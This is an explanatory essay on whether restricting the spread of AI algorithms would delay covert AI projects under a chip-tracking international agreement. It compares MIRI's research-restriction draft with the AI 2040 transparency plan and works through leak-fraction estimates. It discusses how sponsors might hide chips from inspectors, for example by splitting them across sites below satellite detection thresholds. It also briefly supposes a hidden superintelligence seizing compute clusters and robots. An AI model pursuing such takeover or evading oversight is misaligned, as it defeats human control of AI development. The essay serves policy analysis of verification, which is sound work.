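# Restricting the spread of AI algorithms to slow covert AI projects, and what it costs open research

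## Covert AI projects and algorithmic progress

A covert AI project is an AI development programme whose sponsors hide it from the people who verify an international agreement on AI. No such agreement exists yet, but several research groups have drafted one. Most of the drafts would slow or halt work on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) and check compliance largely by tracking chips. A covert project would have only the few chips that inspectors had missed, so it would gain a lot from better methods developed by others. Some writers on AI governance therefore want to limit how fast such methods spread, but the same limits would hide AI research from the scientists, regulators and citizens who have to judge whether the declared projects are safe.

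The matter became less hypothetical in 2026. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after safety incidents, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* to ask the industry to coordinate its speed. The same month, according to Reuters, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. That is far short of a treaty with inspectors, but two detailed designs for such a treaty already exist, and they reach opposite conclusions about openness.

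The older design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Its staff think catastrophe would probably follow if anyone used present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids large training runs, tracks AI chips and restricts research into better AI methods, for decades if necessary.

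The other is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors published in July 2026. They offer it as a recommendation, "Plan A", rather than a forecast. In it, the same two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but companies keep training new models in jointly inspected data centres. Under a policy named total research transparency, nearly all frontier research, though not the trained models, becomes public immediately.

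The MIRI proposal would stop people from finding better AI methods, partly because a covert project could use them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept that a covert project will pick up many of those methods, because they think badly informed regulation of the declared projects is the greater danger.

### Compute, algorithms and data

AI developers work with three inputs, which are compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the processing power of specialised chips. Analysts measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and often measure hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the AI computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Algorithms are the methods developers use to turn compute into a working system. Data are the text, code, images and practice tasks the system learns from. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions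 on Frontier AI Research* that a rule on only one of these inputs still allows progress through the other two.

Drafters still start with chips, because chips are physical objects and very few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors at a handful of sites could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre, and in the worst case governments could halt production. Outsiders can also estimate how many chips are shipped. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Broadcom's shipments of one family of AI chips, the TPU, were 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

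Large collections of chips are also hard to hide once they are running. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten collect evidence that satellites reliably detect sites drawing more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

Epoch AI's analysts used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. They matched only 15% to a particular building, though they were looking only for large sites. Governments with access to sales records would do better. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's scenario, gives the team's estimate that Washington and Beijing could together track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview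 with Kokotajlo, put the share of AI-relevant compute in large, declarable data centres at about 99%. Both estimates come from people who want an agreement between the two governments to look feasible, and no government has tried the exercise. Even if the 98.5% estimate is right, a significant number of chips would be missed, about 300,000 of the 20.2 million.

Physical searches can also miss some data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find those that are under water or otherwise hidden and whose operators keep good security. It is less clear whether anyone could build an underwater site big enough to train a frontier model, a question that *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines.

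### Who might sponsor a covert project

Three kinds of sponsor come up in the proposals, and they would cheat in different ways.

- A government that has signed the agreement. It could set chips aside before inspectors made their first count, and it could use its own intelligence service to protect the site. Scher has in mind something like a secret Manhattan Project. Scher and colleagues expect each of the two main signatories to suspect the other of exactly this, which is why they do not rely on voluntary declarations.
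- A state outside the agreement. It has promised nothing and admits no inspectors. It might even build in the open, in which case the problem is enforcement and not detection, and the MIRI draft turns to export controls, then sanctions and, at the extreme, sabotage or military force.
- A private group. At one end stands an established AI company, with excellent staff, a known address and a habit of obeying the law. At the other end are a few academics who act from conviction on a small budget; Scher expects them to make progress slowly, or through some wholly new approach, if they make any.

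How much a limit on publication could slow a covert project depends on who sponsors it. A signatory government could learn unpublished methods through its spies, and perhaps through its own inspectors and citizens inside the declared projects. A small private group has little to go on except what others publish. A limit would therefore probably hinder the private group, which has the fewest chips, more than the well-equipped government that is the greater worry for treaty drafters.

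### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers build a more capable AI system with the same computing power, or an equally capable one with less. The reduction in computing power is easier to quantify than the gain in capability.

Suppose that a developer needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP this year to train a model to a certain level of skill. Next year someone finds a better training method, and 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough, a third of the compute for the same result. A project that owns 10,000 H100s and adopts the new method can now do what would have taken 30,000 H100s with the old one. Effective compute expresses this in a single figure:

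effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

In the example it goes from 10,000 × 1 to 10,000 × 3, without the purchase of a single chip.

Algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year, according to the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use. This is an average, and some advances have been much larger. They cite a separate estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

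More efficient algorithms would weaken an agreement that relies on limiting chips. The MIRI draft would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored facilities. If efficiency tripled every year, then a year after signature five or six chips could do what 16 could do at the start. After two years it would take fewer than two chips, and after four years about a fifth of one. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a home computer could have a fifth of an H100's capacity. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is a large part of their case for restricting research as well as chips.

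The other camp shares the worry. *Introducing Plan A* argues that once a dangerous system needs only the hardware of a university laboratory, agreements between rivals that do not trust each other become impossible, since anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar view by considering inspections. They argue that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden chips fails first, while the tracking of new ones still works. The two proposals therefore agree that algorithmic progress weakens chip controls, but differ over what to do about it and what to sacrifice in doing so.

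There are two reasons to treat the four-year calculation with caution. First, the threefold rate comes from years in which a growing industry spent freely on research, and an agreement that made such research a crime would presumably slow progress. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. Second, some advances are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefits appear or grow only in large training runs, so a person with one chip or sixteen would gain little from them.

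Algorithmic progress matters more to a covert project than to anyone else, because the project can hardly add chips without attracting notice. It can look for better methods with its own staff, or it can wait for diffusion, the spread of methods from their discoverers to others through publication, imitation, movement of staff or theft. The leak fraction is the share of the declared projects' algorithmic progress that reaches the covert one. If it is near one, the covert project gets almost all of those improvements and is held back only by its hardware. If it is near zero, the project has to rediscover everything on a small cluster and could fall years further behind.

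### Algorithms, weights, data and know-how

"Stealing an AI" can mean stealing several different things, including the algorithms used to build it. In this debate, an algorithm is a procedure, such as the layout of a neural network, the rule by which training adjusts it, or the order in which it is trained on different kinds of material. A few pages are often enough to describe one, and a researcher can memorize the main idea and take it elsewhere. An algorithmic secret is an unpublished algorithm that gives its holder an advantage in building AI.

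Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and the largest systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without having trained it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, and a security team can at least watch for a transfer of that size. A thief who steals weights gets one model, which he can adapt but which starts becoming outdated immediately, whereas a stolen algorithm improves every model he later trains on his own chips. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, therefore treat the security of weights and the security of algorithmic secrets as separate research problems.

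Training data can be as bulky as weights, and a paper that describes a method may not include the data that made it work. This complicates the threefold figure, because Scher and colleagues attribute the rising capability of models at a fixed amount of compute to better data as well as better algorithms. Publishing a method alone would therefore not give a covert project everything that analysts measure as algorithmic progress.

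Know-how is what experienced engineers can do but have never fully written down, such as choosing the settings for a very large training run or noticing early that one is going wrong. It includes a sense of which ideas to drop. Practitioners whom Scher cites report that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. Know-how spreads mostly through people, and Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of them can contribute at the frontier. A covert project might read every paper and still lack anyone with experience of the work.

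### Restricting discovery, restricting publication, keeping secrets

Proposals to "control algorithms" can mean any of three policies, and writers do not always make clear which one they have in mind.

A research restriction forbids or controls certain AI research. Scher and colleagues would allow some sensitive research under monitoring and ban the rest. If people obey the ban, there will be no new methods from the banned research that could leak.

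Publication limits let researchers discover new methods but not publish them. Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms that could help governments verify research restrictions, with separate entries for reviewing papers before publication and for the non-proliferation of algorithms and data.

Algorithmic security means keeping unpublished methods inside the organisation that found them, more by guarding a place than by regulating speech. The measures include locked rooms, limits on who may read the code, searches at the door, and perhaps rules on where researchers may go.

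Governments could adopt any of these measures without the others. A ban on publication with weak security restrains honest authors but not a spy or an engineer who changes employers. Strong security with no rule on publication protects only what a company chooses not to publish. If a research ban holds, it requires neither strong security nor a publication ban, but it also prevents people from learning whatever the banned work would have taught them, including about safety.

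The AI Futures Project's plan calls for the two governments to slow algorithmic progress and forbid some lines of research outright, which puts it closer to MIRI's position on limiting discovery than the word "transparency" suggests. Unlike most advocates of control, the AI Futures Project would publish the research that continues, mainly so that outsiders can examine each safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use). MIRI's proposal would permit much less frontier research, which would leave fewer safety cases to examine and fewer new methods to hide.

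## How slower diffusion would delay a covert project

Put in order, the argument for limiting diffusion has five premises:

1. A covert project has far fewer chips than the declared projects.
2. Better algorithms can stand in for the chips it lacks.
3. Much of the improvement in its algorithms will come from outside, because a small hidden project cannot find everything itself.
4. Governments can reduce what it gets from outside.
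5. The delay that results is long enough to matter.

Hardly anyone disputes that a covert project would be short of chips. The serious disagreements are about how much research it could do alone, and whether algorithms can be kept secret from a government that has its own inspectors in the declared laboratories.

### How few chips

In a side branch of AI 2040, the AI Futures Project assumes that China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. At the start of 2029, the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and roughly half of those go to AI research and development. The declared projects therefore have about 100 million for research, roughly 200 times as many as the covert project.

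The figure of 500,000 is one point in a wide range. The team estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the deal could end up with between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Out of 200 million chips, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The team's median at one point was 1.5 million, without accounting for the chance that inspectors would later find the site. *Introducing Plan A* assumes that 1.5% of chips are missing, which would be 3 million.

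Half a million chips would be hard to hide. At 130 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, they would draw about 650 megawatts. Satellites can reliably detect sites that draw 10 megawatts, so a sponsor would have to spread the chips across about 65 sites to keep each one below that level. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real number of sites would be lower. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally, which would help if the other signatory's declarations were false.

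According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview with Kokotajlo, a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent projects. That is probably right, but a covert project could still be dangerous if it took years longer to reach the level at which the agreement had stopped or slowed everyone else.

### A worked example

This calculation illustrates how late the covert project would be, using a much simpler method than the AI Futures Project's own model. Suppose that on the day the agreement is signed, the covert project has the same algorithms as everyone else and 1/200 of the research chips, and that it cannot add chips. Its algorithms must become 200 times as efficient for its effective compute to equal what the declared projects had on that day.

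Let the declared projects improve algorithmic efficiency by a factor *g* each year. Let *f* be the leak fraction, and let *r* be the yearly factor that the covert project adds through its own research (*r* = 1 means that it adds nothing). Improvements of this kind multiply, so it is easiest to work in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

years to close the gap = ln 200 / (*f* ln *g* + ln *r*)

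The numerator is about 5.3, and *g* is usually taken to be three. RAND, an American research institute, reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months across language models from 2012 to 2023. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, or roughly three.

The only estimates of *f* are guesses. The AI Futures Project guesses that the leak would be about 67% if nearly all research were public. Even full publication would fall well short of 100% because large datasets would not leak with the papers. The guess is 47% for filtered release, in which researchers and computers are inside a guarded site and only edited reports, finished models and the researchers themselves come out. For sealed laboratories, which researchers and auditors may not leave, the guess is 14%. The team calls these numbers very rough, says its members are not security experts, and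 would like forecasts from people who are.

A leak of 67% means that when the declared projects become three times as efficient in a year, the covert one becomes 3^0.67, or about 2.1, times as efficient. At 47% it gains a factor of 1.7 a year, and at 14% a factor of 1.17. The table gives the years needed to close the 200-fold gap. (A *g* of 1.73 is half the pace of a *g* of 3, measured in logarithms.)

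| Policy and leak guess | *g* = 3, no research of its own | *g* = 3, own research adds 1.5 a year | *g* = 1.73, no research of its own | *g* = 1.5, no research of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication, 67% | 7.2 | 4.6 | 14.4 | 19.5 |
| Filtered release, 47% | 10.3 | 5.7 | 21 | 28 |
| Sealed laboratories, 14% | 34 | 9.5 | 69 | 93 |

Sealing the laboratories delays the covert project by 27 years compared with publishing everything if the project does no research of its own, and by five years if its own research improves efficiency by 50% each year. The case for secrecy therefore depends heavily on *r*, the rate at which the project's own research improves efficiency, and there is very little evidence about that rate.

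The figure of 4.6 years is a little too low, and the same problem affects the whole column. The figure is based on the covert project's efficiency growing 3.1-fold a year, faster than that of the declared projects it copies from. This could happen only if its staff kept finding methods that the declared projects had missed. In practice, they would rediscover many methods that had already leaked, and the formula counts these twice. A project that got every declared method immediately, but found none of its own, would need 4.8 years.

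The other assumptions err in both directions. The formula treats every leaked method as fully useful on a small cluster, which is untrue of scale-dependent advances, and assumes that methods reach the project as soon as somebody finds them. Both assumptions make the covert project look faster than it would be. The formula also leaves out the option of running a computation for longer, which makes the project look slower. The project might aim to do, over several years, as much effective computation as the declared projects could do in one year with the methods of signing day. The longer schedule helps most when few methods leak. Without research of its own, the project would need 6.8 years to reach that total under full publication, 9 under filtered release and 22 with sealed laboratories.

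RAND's measure suits this use because a lagging project is trying to match performance that someone else has already reached, and the measure concerns the resources needed to do so. It is weaker evidence that better algorithms can replace the chips a project needs for other work, such as running experiments and operating the finished model, perhaps in thousands of copies.

### How far the answer moves

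A fourteenfold difference in the number of hidden chips changes the delay by less than a factor of two, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the gap. With 2.8 million chips, the gap is 36-fold, and under full publication the project closes it in 4.9 years. With 200,000 chips, the gap is 500-fold and closing it takes 8.4 years. If the covert project does no research of its own, halving either the leak fraction or the logarithm of *g* doubles the delay.

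If *g* is RAND's 2.8 a year instead of three, the delays under the three policies become 7.6, 10.8 and 36 years. That difference matters little next to the uncertainty about whether the historical pace would continue. If AI systems sped up research so much that the halving time fell to four months, *g* would be 8, and the covert project would get its 200-fold gain in 3.8 years under full publication. The same gain under full publication would take 19.5 years if regulators held *g* to 1.5.

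Chips also wear out. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement understood that most chips break after about five years of use, and asked what a covert project would do if it could not buy replacements. If half of the project's chips failed every five years, its delay would rise from 7.2 to 8.9 years under full publication and from 10.3 to 14 years under filtered release. With sealed laboratories, chip losses would almost cancel the gains from new methods, and a project without research of its own would in effect never arrive. The five-year figure is one person's recollection, and a sponsor could run the chips gently or keep spares, but the effect is large enough to justify a proper estimate.

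A steady rate is a simplification, because some progress comes in jumps. The transformer was a 7.2-fold efficiency gain, and one leaked paper of that importance would close 37% of a 200-fold gap, on a logarithmic scale, in a day. A commenter who wants tighter restrictions fears a larger jump, the publication of an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If such an algorithm exists, the average rate of leakage is a poor guide to when a covert project would succeed.

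### The AI Futures Project's own model

*Introducing Plan A* reports that a covert project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems improve their successors so fast that progress runs away. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, which combined a model of AI progress with a model of hidden sites.

One reader found the covert branch's timeline hard to believe. By that reader's account, the hidden project reaches superintelligence in about 2044, although the pause takes full effect in 2030 and superintelligence arrives in 2031 in the scenario where nobody pauses. The reader asked why one year's work should take more than ten, especially when the declared projects publish nearly all their methods. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it.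 With unchanged methods, work that takes 100 million chips one year would take 500,000 chips 200 years. Finishing in 14 years would therefore require a large inflow of better methods.

The simple formula gives about 14 years if 67% of progress leaks, the covert project finds nothing itself, and regulation has halved the declared projects' rate of progress (the column for *g* = 1.73). This may agree with the project's own result partly by luck, since the two calculations are built differently. The assumed leakage and slower progress do fit the scenario's policy of publishing methods while slowing their discovery.

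*Plan A* does not claim much confidence in its model. In its list of suggestions for further work, it reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects throughout the writing and remain substantially uncertain.

### Research inside the covert project

A serious objection to the premise that much of the project's progress comes from outside is that its own AI models could do the research. A government that cheats can copy its best models onto the hidden chips before the inspectors arrive, and those models can write code, run experiments and look for better algorithms. Each improvement would make them better researchers, so *r* might grow from year to year, although the formula holds it constant. Past some point, the project would need little outside research.

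A member of the AI Futures Project has described how a covert project could advance with no outside research to draw on. He or she was replying to a commenter who had proposed that governments dismantle the chip industry and destroy a large share of existing chips. In the scenario, a hidden site has 100,000 chips, and its staff make one or two orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress by themselves between 2030 and 2040. They are then a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence probably follows a few years after that.

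One or two orders of magnitude in ten years means an *r* of between 1.26 and 1.58. The team imagined this case rather than measuring it, but it gives some idea of what they find plausible. At those rates, a project that learned nothing from outside would close a 200-fold gap in 11.5 to 23 years. If *r* is 1.5, even perfect secrecy delays the project by at most 13 years.

The best reply is that automated researchers run on chips and need more chips to test their ideas, so a project with 1/200 of the declared projects' hardware should make discoveries more slowly. The size of the slowdown depends on how strongly research responds to compute. If *r* is 3 for the declared projects, the covert project can reach 1.5 only by progressing at 37% of their pace, measured in logarithms. That requires each doubling of research compute to add only about 14% to the pace of discovery. If the pace instead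 rises with the square root of compute, the covert project progresses at 7% of the declared pace, its *r* is about 1.08, and the three policies give delays of 6.5, 8.9 and 23 years. Secrecy would then matter a great deal. The disagreement over automated research is largely about how much the pace of discovery depends on compute.

The date of the agreement also matters, because a government that signs late may already have a model that does most of its AI research, which it can hide. In AI 2040, the deal begins about a year before AI systems can take over the coding in AI research. One member of the team thinks covert projects look manageable on that schedule, would be easier to manage if the deal began earlier, and would be much more worrying if it began after AI systems could take over the coding.

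Automated researchers could also strengthen the case for secrecy, because they would presumably be good at reading papers. A human team has to choose which of a thousand papers to try, while a project with capable AI systems could work through far more of them and fill in missing details. Under full publication, these systems would then raise *f* as well as *r*. But no limit on diffusion can stop a covert project's staff from pursuing, and discovering for themselves, methods that the agreement forbids to everyone else.

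### Slowing discovery or stopping leaks

The covert project's inflow from outside depends on *f* multiplied by ln *g*, so governments can reduce it either by stopping leaks or by slowing discovery. By the AI Futures Project's guesses, moving from full publication to filtered release would reduce the inflow as much as slowing discovery by 30%, and moving to sealed laboratories would reduce it as much as slowing discovery by almost 80%.

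Unpublished methods accumulate in sealed laboratories, and a yearly leak fraction doesn't capture the risk of losing them all at once. If the declared projects keep improving threefold a year in secret, then a little under five years after signature they hold methods that are together worth a factor of 200. A single spy or disgruntled engineer who passed these on could close the whole gap. RAND warns that this kind of theft or leakage could compress years of AI progress. The 34-year delay in the table assumes that no such breach ever happens. Slower discovery leaves less to steal. At *g* = 1.5, the accumulated methods take 13 years to reach the same value.

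One critic of the scenario thinks regulators could slow discovery by a factor of two at best. In the critic's example, a lenient regulator lets an Indian company publish a vague paper about a training dataset, and academics notice that the company's model seems subtly smarter. The American agency responsible has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it raises the matter with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over such a small improvement. The critic thinks governments are much better at controlling chips and the machines that make them.

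The story is invented, but its mechanism is believable, and the critic's ceiling is a useful test case. A twofold slowdown with full publication would delay a covert project by 14.4 years if the project did no research of its own. Filtered release without any slowdown would delay it by 10.3 years. Based on these guesses, even disappointing regulation of research would cause a longer delay than a moderately strict policy on leaks, though a shorter one than sealed laboratories that never leaked.

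Limits on sharing would also slow the declared projects, because they could no longer learn from one another. The commenter who wants tighter restrictions considers this most of the benefit. The AI Futures Project expects publication to slow discovery too, because a company that must reveal its methods immediately has less reason to pay for developing them. But publication might attract talented researchers who care about credit. According to one commenter, a member of the team found this objection compelling when an interviewer raised it, and said that the slowdown would have to come mainly from regulation.

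AI 2040's way of slowing discovery has a drawback. Companies make up for slower algorithmic progress by adding chips, which do not leak to a covert project as algorithms can. *Plan A* acknowledges Tom Davidson's criticism that this builds up "dry tinder", a large stock of compute that companies could quickly turn to forbidden research if the agreement broke down. Restricting chips instead of algorithms would avoid this buildup, but it would let more new methods reach the covert project.

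### A signatory that cheats

Secrecy is least effective against the sponsor with the most chips. Any agreement that lets frontier research continue needs inspectors who understand that research, and neither the United States nor China will let the other choose all of them. The AI Futures Project expects that people who regularly enter and leave the data centres will report most of the algorithms to their governments. Its 47% guess for filtered release covers all sponsors, but the figure for a signatory is probably closer to the 67% for full publication, because the signatory's own auditors and researchers see the material before anyone edits it.

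One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed confining advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, making disclosure a serious crime, and permanently stationing Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another objected by asking what would happen if somebody inside found an extremely efficient route to superintelligence. Both governments would then have it, and each could use it in secret. The deal would survive only if each was frightened enough to abstain while knowing that the other might not, and a government willing to sign a treaty might not be that frightened.

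The first commenter conceded most of the point. This commenter thought it would be better for two governments to have the algorithm than for everyone to have it, but still put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% if only the two governments had it. The commenter saw the purpose of the restrictions as postponing the discovery. That position is coherent, but it implies that the restrictions would hinder a cheating signatory mainly by slowing research, and that hiding the results from third parties would contribute little.

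Isolating the auditors along with the researchers would in principle keep the methods from the auditors' own governments. But each government would then have to trust auditors it could not question about what they had seen, and governments capable of that trust would have little need for such an elaborate agreement.

The critic who doubted the regulators also thinks signatories might not cheat, because the political will for such a deal would exist only if both governments were truly afraid of AI. The critic puts the chance that spies would uncover a covert project above 70% and expects the other side to bomb it. Another commenter replied that frightened governments would still have an incentive to cheat. Each side gains from having AI slightly more powerful than the level that is best for both together, so they would write a lower limit into the treaty and then exceed that too. The critic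 answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when doing so is against their interests. However, the designs discussed here assume that the two sides cannot rely on this, and a government willing to gamble might still start a covert project despite a 70% chance of discovery.

The argument that slower diffusion would delay a covert project is weak when a signatory runs the project. Only the claim that better algorithms can replace chips fully applies to a signatory, and that claim is the reason to worry about covert projects.

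### Outside states and private groups

The argument applies better to a state outside the agreement. Such a state has no auditors in the declared laboratories, and if the United States and China control the supply of new chips, it is limited to the chips it already owns or can smuggle. *Introducing Plan A* even says that no other country can do much with AI. If the state hides 100,000 H100-equivalents, the gap is 1,000-fold. With *g* = 3 and no research of its own, it would need 9.4 years under full publication, 13.4 under filtered release and 45 with sealed laboratories. Whether restrictions could hold it to the lower leak fractions depends on its spies, and a country with a good intelligence service and few chips has a strong incentive to concentrate on stealing methods.

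Secrecy would delay a private group, as its advocates hope, because such a group relies on public sources. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as satellites may miss at a single site, the group would face a 10,000-fold gap and need 12.5 years under full publication or 18 under filtered release. With the 16 chips that the MIRI draft lets people keep unmonitored, it would need 21 years even if the declared projects published everything and kept improving threefold a year. Few assumptions about AI hold for 21 years, but a timescale of that order explains why MIRI, which wants an agreement to last for decades, worries about small groups more than the AI Futures Project does.

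Rules on publication would also leave distillation open to anyone, including private groups. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one and can acquire some of its abilities without knowing how it was built. IFP recommends that several American agencies help companies counter distillation by adversaries. In AI 2040, frontier models remain available to the public, so a covert project could buy access like any other customer.

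### Whether the delay is long enough

The delay needed depends on the agreement's purpose. AI 2040 needs about ten years, from the pause in 2030 until its governments trust AI systems enough to hand them some powers in 2040. A delay of 7.2 years would be too short, and one of 14.4 years would be enough. The MIRI proposal may need several decades. If a research ban cut *g* to 1.1, outside methods alone would take more than 80 years to close a 200-fold gap, even with a 67% leak. But a covert project would not obey the ban, and with an *r* of 1.5 its own work would close the gap in 13 years. For an agreement that has to last several decades, finding the hidden chips therefore matters more than any restriction on papers.

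Agreements also end for other reasons. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement ended as quickly as the Iran deal, it would not matter whether the delay was seven years or ten.

Delay also gives inspectors more time to search. If they have a 10% chance each year of finding the covert project, its chance of staying hidden is about 48% over 7 years, 35% over 10 years and 3% over 34 years. The AI Futures Project thinks it very likely that somebody would find a project with 500,000 chips. It also expects better tools by 2040, including reliable lie detectors and ways to audit a data centre without exposing private data. One author put the chance of such lie detectors at about two in three if AI development pauses at the level of top human experts. Delay would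 help less without these tools.

The danger from a successful covert project also depends on what the rest of the world has at the time. Where declared projects keep advancing, as in AI 2040, a hidden site with 100,000 chips gives its owner little strategic advantage, but after a complete shutdown the same site might be the most capable AI project on Earth. The member of the AI Futures Project who drew this comparison did not think the outcome in that case was obvious. The critic who favours dismantling the chip industry sees more danger in AI 2040's world, where a hidden superintelligence could try to seize existing large clusters and a robot workforce. In a world with few chips and few robots, it would first have to build up industry, which other governments would see and could bomb.

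## Which advances a small project could use

The leak fraction is a single number for all algorithmic progress, but advances differ in how easily they spread and how much they would help a covert project. Some methods would reach such a project but barely help it, while others would help it greatly but are hard to get out of the laboratory that made them. It is therefore useful to consider whether someone can write each advance down and pass it on, and whether it helps a project with few chips.

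A footnote in AI 2040 makes a similar distinction. It classes new architectures and better optimisation algorithms as easy to communicate. It also lists advances that spread poorly, including huge libraries of training environments, software designed together with hardware, and methods that depend on scale. Many of the scale-dependent methods don't fit that list well, because they spread as easily as any other idea, even though only the owners of large clusters benefit from them.

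### What travels easily and what does not

Rotary position embedding is a small change to a model's architecture that fits in a few lines of code. A transformer compares the words of a passage with one another, but the comparison alone ignores their order. The method takes the list of numbers that represents each word and rotates it through an angle that depends on the word's place in the passage, so that the result of comparing two words depends on how far apart they are.

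Optimisers, the rules that adjust a model's weights after each batch of training data, are just as portable. AdamW, a common one, averages the recent corrections to each weight, takes smaller steps where those corrections have been large, and separately shrinks all the weights a little. A competent programmer could implement it from the paper in an afternoon.

A library of training environments is much harder to pass on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. An environment consists of a task, its simulated surroundings and its scoring program. The discussion of Steven Byrnes's 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* includes the example of teaching an AI to run a restaurant. Developers might collect emails and files from many successful restaurateurs, or build a "Sim Restaurant" for the AI to practise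 in, and they would then have to do something similar for every other trade.

A paper can describe the simulator, but the reader still has to build it or obtain the files. *AI 2040 transparency plan* would keep much of the training data secret and cap the information leaving a research data centre at about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a ten-page description takes less than a second to send, but a ten-terabyte library takes almost four months. A covert project might have its own AI models write substitutes for the missing files, which would weaken this barrier.

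Some software is of little use without a particular chip. For example, developers can do much of the arithmetic in training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which saves memory and time. The H100 has circuits for the 8-bit floating-point format, but its predecessor, the A100, does not. A project with smuggled A100s would not get the speedup even if it knew the technique. When engineers design a new chip and its software together, an outsider would need the chip as well as the software.

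The "Chinchilla" rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, is a scale-dependent advance. A developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more training text. Earlier guidance favoured larger models, but the DeepMind team found that both should grow together, with about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each weight. The rule is easy to share, but following it saves little compute in small training runs and a great deal in very large ones.

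| | Helps a project with few chips | Helps mainly those with many or special chips |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to pass on | Rotary position embedding, AdamW | The Chinchilla rule, methods for splitting training across thousands of chips |
| Hard to pass on | Libraries of training environments | Software designed together with a new chip |

Limits on publication would matter most for advances in the top left cell. A small project could barely use those in the top right cell, and for those in the bottom row, limits would add little to the existing difficulty.

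### What a small cluster can discover

A covert project also needs chips for its own experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how many chips past discoveries took. Barnett works at MIRI, which favours restrictions on research, so a finding that researchers can discover a lot with little hardware would support its position. However, readers can check the method because the paper lists its estimate for each innovation.

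He started with two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had described their training in unusual detail. From the reports on these models and their predecessors, he listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. He included only methods that the developers had used or had cited as the inspiration for something they used. For each innovation, he added up the operations in all the training runs reported in the original paper and noted the combined speed of the hardware.

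Some of these advances, such as the transformer, took little computing power to develop. The transformer's inventors used one machine with eight P100 chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. All their reported experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Here and in the estimates below, I assume an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 40% of its peak. At that rate, one chip could repeat the experiments in 28 hours.

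About half of the 36 innovations could have been developed under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Scher puts the second cap at around 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could do in four days. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of those nine were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so their inventors could show that they worked without training a whole model.

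The share would have been higher for a project willing to run its chips for longer. By the figures in Barnett's table, 29 of the 36 advances took less than 10²³ operations, about what eight H100s can do in a year. Eight of those 29 used more hardware at one time than eight H100s provide, but most of these were methods for spreading training over many chips, which a small group would not need.

Such computing requirements would hardly burden a government's covert project. The published experiments behind all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could repeat them in a little over four days, and a project with 500,000 could do so in about two hours. A private group could easily hide eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

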